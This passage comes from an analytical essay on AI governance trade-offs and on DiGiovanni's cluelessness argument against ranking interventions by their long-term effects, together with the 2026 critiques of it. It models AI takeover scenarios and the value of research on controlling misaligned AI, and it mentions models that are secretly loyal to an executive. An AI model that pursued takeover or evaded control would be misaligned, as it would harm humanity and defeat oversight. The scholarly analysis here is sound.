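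### How interventions change each other's profiles

An intervention's profile also depends on what other policies are in place. For example, the effects of a pause agreement between rival countries depend heavily on whether anyone can verify compliance.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) identify three dangers of racing: a rival might win, the race might start a war, and humanity might lose control of AI. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two countries could disagree widely about who is stronger. If one feared the other was about to gain a decisive advantage, it might be quick to attack in a crisis.

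An unverified pause could reduce the danger of losing control of AI but leave these fears in place, because each government might suspect the other of cheating. Chip inspections would ease that suspicion.

Invented numbers can illustrate the effect of combining the policies. Suppose that S starts at 80% and that a two-year halt raises it by 3.8 points if every country complies. If a country cheats, S falls by 5 points instead, and F loses 5% of its value because the cheating country ends up in charge. The chance of cheating is 40% without verification and 5% with it. The monitoring used for verification has a 4% chance of becoming permanent surveillance that halves F, which is an expected loss of 2% of F.

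| Policy | Change in S | Expected loss as a share of F | Change in S × F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause without verification | +0.3 points | 2.0% | −1.7% |
| Verification without a pause | None | 2.0% | −2.0% |
| Pause with verification | +3.4 points | 2.25% | +1.9% |

Each policy is harmful on its own, but together they are good. An analyst who evaluated them separately and added the results would reject both. The combination stays good as long as the chance of permanent surveillance is below about 7.5%, so a reliable expiry date for the monitoring would help keep the chance below that level.

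Some interventions work badly together. A halt becomes less effective if people can keep improving powerful open models. Forethought also warns that some attempts to stop one country from dominating the world could add to an international arms race. If non-American democracies built up their own chip industries, for example, power would be more evenly spread, but more countries might be able to race. A treaty on the use of those chips would reduce this danger.

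Interactions between policies can also determine which should come first. Governments that test chip-tracking methods before agreeing on a halt will have them ready if a crisis makes a halt politically possible. If they start the halt first, they may spend most of it arguing about inspections.

### Whether caution serves both goals

A more optimistic claim in the 2025 debate was that these conflicts are uncommon because caution makes both survival and a good future more likely. In the discussion that Tremlett hosted, somebody asked what people would do differently if they decided that improving the future mattered more than preventing extinction. A participant called OscarD found it surprisingly hard to think of important examples. A wiser and more careful transition to superintelligence would make extinction, human takeover and suffering among digital minds less likely.

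OscarD called this agreement possibly suspicious. There is good reason to suspect it, since people who have spent years on AI safety would like to believe that their work serves every goal. A commenter who works on AI safety made the same point under MichaelStJules's post about the belief that such work does more good than harm.

MacAskill distinguished four activities: making sure intelligent life from Earth has a future at all, making futures under human control better, making futures under AI control better, and making human control more likely. Research on preventing AI systems from escaping human control mainly makes that control more likely. Work on the rights of digital minds mainly improves futures under human control, and giving AI good values could improve futures under either human or AI control. So when people choose between specific projects, the goals diverge more than one would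 expect from the general advice to be careful.

Even projects that people call alignment can conflict. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) contrasts researchers who want AI to show good social judgement with those who mainly want to avoid takeover. Good judgement often requires greater competence, and competence makes a takeover possible.

The six interventions support OscarD's claim in some cases but not in others. Caution seems to serve both goals when it lets more people notice or stop a mistake. Independent auditors can find a model that is misaligned or secretly loyal to an executive, and binding limits on executives make both a reckless launch and a coup harder. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) helps explain why the same measure can serve both goals. One group's control sometimes grows at another's expense, but it doesn't have to, and several groups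 can lose control at once. The paper cites an estimate that three companies accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through APIs, so a failure at one of them could affect many businesses at the same time.

Caution serves the two goals less well when it works by giving fewer people access to AI. Restricting all frontier weights keeps them from the public as well as from terrorists, and a single national project is easier to secure but also easier to turn into a dictatorship. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe, and that much depends on accountability and on whether people can challenge decisions.

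The two goals can also favour different endings to the same policy. In the discussion, Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global halt, put the chance that misaligned superintelligence wipes out all life this century at about 90% without a halt. Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, replied that trajectory could still matter more. If the risk is 90%, eliminating it multiplies the expected value of the future by 10. If the best futures are 1,000 times better than the default, securing one of them multiplies the expected value by 1,000, even if the risk stays the same. (John gave this multiplier as 100, but his assumptions imply 1,000.) Colbourn answered that the best futures depend on aligning superintelligence, which nobody has shown to be possible.

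Somebody who cares mainly about survival and somebody who cares mainly about trajectory both have a reason to want more time. But the first would end a halt once superintelligence could be built safely, while the second might want it to continue until governments had also agreed on who would control the superintelligence and what values it should have.

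## Whether the sign can be known at all

The break-even rule needs at least a rough estimate of how much an intervention changes S and F. Anthony DiGiovanni argues that nobody understands the total effects of such interventions well enough to say whether they do more good than harm. He made the case in an essay series on the EA Forum, most fully in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025). In June 2026 he restated it in *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026). It has three premises:

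1. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, we need some reason to expect that its total consequences are better. "Impartial" means that everyone's welfare counts equally, wherever and whenever they live.
2. If our picture of the consequences is too coarse, we have no such reason, and the two actions are incomparable.
3. For any two actions open to us today, our picture is that coarse.

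If he is right, even people who agree completely about morality have no impartial reason to prefer any action to any other.

### Unawareness and imprecise expected value

Unawareness is a deeper kind of ignorance than not knowing which face of a die will come up, since we at least know the die has six faces. Some possible outcomes have never occurred to us, and we can picture others only as crude categories, such as "misaligned AI takes over", that cover futures of very different value.

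In that category, the AI might turn everything within reach into paperclips, or it might take over but leave humans 1% of the reachable universe. DiGiovanni imagines giving these two futures weights of 80% and 20%, or the reverse. If the paperclip future is worth nothing and the other is worth 1% of the best feasible future, the expected value of a takeover is 0.2% on the first weighting and 0.8% on the second. If the evidence doesn't favour either weighting, DiGiovanni thinks we should keep both. An imprecise expected value is the set of expected values from all the reasonable weightings.

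On his rule, option A is better than option B only if A has the higher expected value under every reasonable set of probabilities. Philosophers call this the maximality rule. Mogensen had already used it in "Maximal Cluelessness" to argue against many of the priorities that effective altruists propose. If each option has the higher expected value under some reasonable set of probabilities, the two are incomparable, which is different from being equally good. Adding a small bonus to one of two equally good options would make it the better one, but adding it to one of two incomparable options usually leaves them incomparable.

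DiGiovanni gives the example of someone who campaigns for the welfare of digital minds, then learns that the campaign might increase public sympathy for misaligned AI and so help it take over. How much more pessimistic this person should become about effects that nobody has thought of yet, if at all, depends on why people think of some effects and miss others. Activists may more easily think of reasons to act, and anxious people may more easily think of dangers.

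Dividing the future into finer categories doesn't solve the problem. Ten yes-or-no questions already produce 1,024 categories, and each still contains both good and bad futures.

### A model with four outcomes

DiGiovanni applies his argument to research on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned. He assumes that one of four outcomes will soon be locked in, and that the research matters only by changing their probabilities. The table gives his ranges and the figures he uses in one example. The units of value are arbitrary.

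| What gets locked in | Change in probability, range | Change used | Value, range | Value used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI values | −0.02 to +0.01 | −0.020 | 0 to 1 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent human values | −0.005 to +0.01 | +0.010 | 0.2 to 2 | 2.0 or 0.2 |
| Malevolent human values | Whatever makes the changes sum to zero | +0.001 | −0.5 to +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Everything else | −0.021 to +0.026 | +0.009 | −0.2 to +1.5 | 0 |

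If the benevolent outcome is worth 2.0, the research changes the value of the future by

(−0.020 × 0.7) + (0.010 × 2.0) + (0.001 × −0.2) + (0.009 × 0) = +0.0058.

If it is worth 0.2 and nothing else changes, the total falls to −0.0122. The break-even value is 1.42, well inside DiGiovanni's range.

In both cases the research cuts the chance of rogue AI by two percentage points, as intended. It does harm in the second case because the benevolent humans make worse use of the future than the AI would have. They might, for example, be more stubborn about philosophy or less cooperative.

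DiGiovanni says he pulled these numbers "out of thin air", to illustrate his claim that we have no good reason to choose narrower ranges. He also rejects averaging the two totals, since weighting them equally would be another arbitrary choice. The model shows how easily the verdict on control research can be reversed if ranges this wide are reasonable, but it can't show that the research is useless.

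### Testing one intervention

DiGiovanni uses two tests to look for weak points in a plan. A plan has outcome robustness if the outcome it aims for is really better, and implementation robustness if it makes that outcome more likely without side effects that outweigh the benefit.

The example above fails the test of outcome robustness, and another of his examples fails on implementation. In that example, control research cuts the chance of rogue AI by 0.2 percentage points. The total is +0.0010 if all of that probability goes to benevolent humans, but −0.0003 if four-fifths of it goes to "everything else", which could include a great power war.

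Binding limits on the executives of AI companies are a good test case because they had the clearest positive profile in the classification. They are partly meant to prevent a coup. In the earlier illustration, a future with shared power was worth 12% of the best feasible future, a future after AI takeover 2%, and a dictatorship 1%. If the limits move one percentage point of probability from dictatorship to shared power, they raise the expected value of the future by 0.11% of the value of the best feasible one.

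The limits have a large margin for error on outcome robustness, since shared power only has to be worth more than 1%, but that margin is based on invented figures. If competition gradually disempowers everyone, a future that starts with shared power could also end up close to worthless. DiGiovanni would add stranger possibilities, such as how each kind of civilisation would treat aliens.

Implementation is harder, because the limits could slow the companies that accept them and let a careless newcomer take the lead. They could also give too much power to the officials who enforce them. Each percentage point of probability that moves from shared power to AI takeover lowers value by 0.10 points, so the limits do harm if they add more than 1.1 points of takeover risk for each point of dictatorship risk they remove. An added risk that large seems unlikely if all the leading companies are bound,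 but it is hard to dismiss every estimate that high as unreasonable. Under DiGiovanni's rule, a single reasonable estimate that high would make the limits incomparable with doing nothing.

Efforts to raise S must also pass the outcome test. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) points out that forecasts in many fields become unreliable within decades, while arguments for preventing extinction often assume good lives for hundreds of millions of years. It argues that if we know nothing about the far future, we should treat good and bad futures as equally likely. F is then zero in expectation, and preventing extinction is worth little more than the present lives it saves. DiGiovanni would object too, because he thinks a value of exactly zero is as arbitrary as any other precise number.

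### The standard replies

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend giving priority to the far future in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They doubt that any reasonable estimate of what work on AI risk achieves is as low as 0.001 lives saved per $100, or one life per $100,000. DiGiovanni replies that this greatly understates how often such work could backfire. To meet his standard, they would have to rule out every estimate on which the work does net harm, even if most estimates were high.

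They also argue that unawareness is just more uncertainty, and that we can make trade-offs under both. DiGiovanni answers that a trade-off requires outcomes specific enough to have a value, and that we don't have such outcomes under unawareness.

MacAskill has said that the chance of an action doing unexpected harm cancels against the chance of it doing even more good than expected. DiGiovanni replies that not knowing which outweighs the other is no reason to think they balance exactly. Exact cancellation does work in some cases. In *AMA* (Tremlett and DiGiovanni, 2026), a question-and-answer session, DiGiovanni agrees that a coin has exactly a one-half chance of landing on either side if it is drawn from an urn in which every biased coin has a partner equally biased towards the other side. The contents of the urn guarantee that symmetry, but nothing guarantees it for AI policy.

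DiGiovanni adds that discovering a new harm should change our view of the effects we haven't discovered, so they can't stay perfectly balanced. One commenter saw this as good news, since we could then adjust our estimates in the direction of the evidence. DiGiovanni answered that the evidence points in several directions and doesn't settle how far to adjust in each. He seems right that we can't justify assuming the undiscovered effects cancel exactly. But the imbalance also has to be large compared with the effects we can see, and whether it is depends on his claim about how wide the ranges should be.

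A critic named Lewis argues that because people forecast hard geopolitical questions better than chance, their guesses about which actions are better should also be worth something. DiGiovanni replies that nobody has ever checked a guess about total consequences against the truth. He adds that our intuitions might instead reflect which arguments we happened to hear, and he sees no principled way to weigh that worry against the forecasting record. His reply is strong for effects millions of years away but weaker for the next ten years, when many of the steps in an intervention's causal chain will succeed or fail.

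Perhaps we can use simple rules instead of expected values. *A case for ignoring unawareness* (Crisford, 2026) proposes preferring simpler, more robust arguments. One such rule could be the earlier observation that caution works best when it lets more people notice or stop a mistake. DiGiovanni would ask why following this rule should lead to better consequences overall. Aviation provides some evidence that the rule prevents accidents, but none about its effects on the distant future.

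**Ordinary decisions have the same problem.** The AI researcher Richard Ngo points out that people never have a complete model of a decision, yet we don't consider them clueless about everyday choices. DiGiovanni accepts that the difference is one of degree. In everyday matters we usually understand the mechanism well or have a record of success, so any reasonable way of filling in the details gives the same answer. He thinks the answer for the far future depends on how we fill them in.

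*The Train to Arbitraryland* (Buhler, 2026) is a short story about when the sign of an intervention can be known. At the first station, the passengers only have to agree not to press a button that is certain to cause human extinction. At later stations they have to stop a hostile superintelligence, then a group of murderous bioengineers, and eventually persuade the American government to take nuclear risks more seriously.

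Each step adds ways for a good action to backfire. The story calls one of these the Smokey Bear effect, after the American mascot for preventing forest fires. Putting out every small fire can make a later one worse, and preventing a small disaster could likewise leave humanity less prepared for a big one. The character who speaks for DiGiovanni stops judging the options comparable before the first realistic case, but can't say exactly where the border is. A distinction can be useful even if its border is vague, but the vagueness leaves open whether the options in a few real decisions can be compared. A well-understood measure such as reporting accidents promptly seems a better candidate than a policy that could start a war.

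*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026) compares the argument for cluelessness to radical scepticism, the view that we can't know whether the external world exists. If we gave up every belief we couldn't prove to a sceptic, we would have almost none left. The comparison is only partly fair, because everyday experience supports our belief in the external world, but we have no experience of the far future.

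### How often people have been wrong about what helps

DiGiovanni's third premise also rests on history. Greaves and MacAskill themselves imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the far future. They might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, without knowing that helping to start the scientific revolution would matter much more. We may be similarly unaware of what would matter most.

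In *AMA*, Ben West asked for the clearest case of a new consideration turning an action from good to bad. DiGiovanni suggested campaigns against eating beef. Many people who cared about animals thought these campaigns were clearly good until they considered that people might eat chicken instead, which makes many more animals suffer for the same amount of meat.

West wasn't convinced, because he had read about that problem years earlier and thought people had misjudged a known risk instead of missing an unknown one. He said the same about early campaigns to warn the public about AI. Bostrom had written in 2011 about the danger of drawing attention to a harmful idea, so people could have foreseen that warnings might also attract developers. West's impression is that the search for completely new considerations has slowed and recent work mostly refines old ones. DiGiovanni replied that people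 may have known of these risks only in outline, which he also counts as unawareness.

That reply makes his claim harder to test, because almost any misjudgement can be described as too vague a picture of a known risk. But West's evidence is also weak, since people may have stopped finding new considerations because they stopped looking.

### The 2026 critiques

The EA Forum's August 2026 competition for responses to DiGiovanni's argument received 76 essays. The judges were DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, who has also written about cluelessness. According to *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026), the judges saw promise in the winning essays but hadn't significantly changed their minds, and they didn't award the special prize of up to $50,000. DiGiovanni was judging criticism of his own argument, so the result is only weak evidence that the argument is right.

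Elliott Thornley won first prize for arguing that DiGiovanni's rule can rank some actions if we may choose at random. Suppose nobody can narrow the probability that alignment is easy beyond a range of 5% to 95%. Project A saves ten lives if alignment is easy and none if it is hard. Project B does the opposite, and project C saves one life either way. A saves half a life in expectation if the probability is 5%, and so does B if it is 95%, so neither beats C across the whole range. But tossing a coin to choose between A and B saves five lives in expectation whatever the probability, so the coin toss beats C.

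Thornley concludes that we should avoid options that aren't best under any reasonable estimate, and may choose an option that is uniquely best under at least one. Clifton found the argument neat but thought that being best under one estimate is very weak support. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one estimate but terrible under a second that favours leaving to campaign for a pause. Thornley's rule could allow both choices, so it wouldn't help a researcher decide between them.

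Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, which shared second prize, attacks the rule itself. Suppose that an action might prevent a group of people from being tortured for life, but that on one estimate it adds a nanosecond of torture. DiGiovanni's rule makes the action incomparable with doing nothing. Vinding finds it implausible that one outlying estimate should have a veto, and argues that an action can be better to a degree. If its expected value compared with doing nothing ranges from a negative number L to a positive number U, one simple measure is

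D = (L + U) / (U − L),

which runs from −1 (fully worse) to 1 (fully better). In the torture case D is almost exactly 1.

But this measure gives little support for control research in DiGiovanni's example. If we allow every combination of figures in his ranges, the total runs from about −0.085 to +0.092. D is then about 0.04, barely above zero, and moving the lower end to −0.093 would make it negative. Vinding's objection to the veto is convincing, but abandoning the veto helps only if we can also defend narrower or more lopsided ranges. Similarly, DiGiovanni says in the comments that he thinks the ends of the ranges are too vague to show which side is larger.

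### Simulated agents and worst cases

Two entries that won no prize tested what the argument means in practice. Claude Fable 5 wrote *The Learning Trap* (2026) and ran its simulations, and a forum member, dan.pandori, submitted it. In one simulation, agents chose between ten interventions, about half of them harmful, and a safe option worth zero. They received noisy feedback over 500 steps, and the simulation ran 300 times.

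An agent with precise probabilities earned about 661 on average. An agent with imprecise probabilities that picked at random among incomparable options earned about 670, a difference that was not statistically significant. A third agent took the safe option whenever no intervention clearly beat it. It earned nothing, because it never acted and so never learned which interventions were good.

A second simulation removed the feedback. Across 200,000 single decisions, acting on a best guess did no better than tossing a coin. The essay treats this as a concession to DiGiovanni, but the guesses could hardly have done better, because they were programmed to have no connection to the truth. The dispute is about whether our own guesses have some connection to the truth.

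The third model compares staying with something familiar, worth 1 per step, and exploring something new. With probability p the new thing is worth 2 per step, and otherwise it does a single harm of 50. Over T steps, exploring is better when roughly

p × T > (1 − p) × 50.

This requires p to be above about a third if T is 100, but only above 9% if T is 500. So even under DiGiovanni's rule, someone who knows only that p is between 15% and 90% should explore if 500 steps are left.

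DiGiovanni made three objections. First, he had argued only that we have no impartial reason to prefer anything to inaction, not that we should default to it. Second, learning about some considerations doesn't mean learning about all the ones that could reverse the answer. Third, nobody knows T. If p could be as low as 15%, exploring is better under every estimate only when T is above about 283, and humanity may have less time than that before it locks in its values. This third objection is especially strong for AI, where exploring could itself make the lock-in happen sooner.

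*From Cluelessness to Clarity* (2026) proposes choosing the option whose worst case is least bad, and applies this rule to an AI pause. Without a pause, the worst case is that companies deploy a misaligned system before anyone notices the problem. With a pause, it is that reckless developers carry on while careful ones build up an overhang. The essay treats these as equally severe, so the rule also produces a tie. It then recommends asking how far practical measures, such as testing, staged releases and safety agreements, could improve each worst case.

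That is useful advice for designing a pause. But a rule based only on worst cases doesn't account for how likely they are. Under such a rule, a pause that cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 2% would still rank the same as no pause if the worst outcome stayed the same.

### What to do without a ranking

People who can't compare total consequences can still act on other values, such as honesty, compassion or keeping promises, so DiGiovanni doesn't conclude that nothing matters. Somebody who accepts his argument could support a halt because nobody should gamble with other people's lives without their consent, or protect whistleblowers because punishing honesty is wrong. But they couldn't claim to know that these policies make the universe better overall.

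Another response, called bracketing, is to set aside the effects we are clueless about and decide based on the rest. The other essay that shared second prize defends a version in which we ask which action is better for particular people. DiGiovanni thinks bracketing arguably favours causes that help people soon. In AI policy, that would mean giving more weight to preventing pandemics and cyberattacks in the next few years than to who settles distant galaxies. But he and Clifton doubt bracketing gives clear answers, because even a donation to a malaria charity is probably good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

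DiGiovanni argues that people who think we should still form best guesses need to account for as many strange considerations as they can, including the ones that are hard to estimate.

Vinding would put research first, to improve the estimates used in later decisions. He would also build up money and skilled people that can move to whatever turns out to matter, and support more specific projects in proportion to how well justified they are. Evaluations, delayed release of model weights and halts with an expiry date fit this approach because they provide information or keep options open.

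DiGiovanni doubts that even learning more before acting is clearly better than acting now. Suppose there are two reasonable estimates of an action's value. If we think carefully, we will choose an action worth +1 on both. If we don't, we will choose one worth +5 on the first and −5 on the second. The action we choose after thinking is better than doing nothing on both estimates, but on the first it is worse than what we would otherwise have done. Building up resources has a further problem, because money and talent might speed up AI or strengthen a group that later locks in bad values.

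By Vinding's measure, the careful action in this example is still better, because its value of exactly +1 is higher than 0, the midpoint of the other action's range of −5 to +5. So the case for keeping options open depends partly on rejecting DiGiovanni's rule, and partly on whether waiting keeps them open, which it may not if rivals carry on.

DiGiovanni accepts that much better evidence and theories could one day make some actions comparable, and that sufficiently advanced AI might provide them. He is less hopeful about AI that only forecasts the next few years well, because he doubts its accuracy would carry over to the far future.
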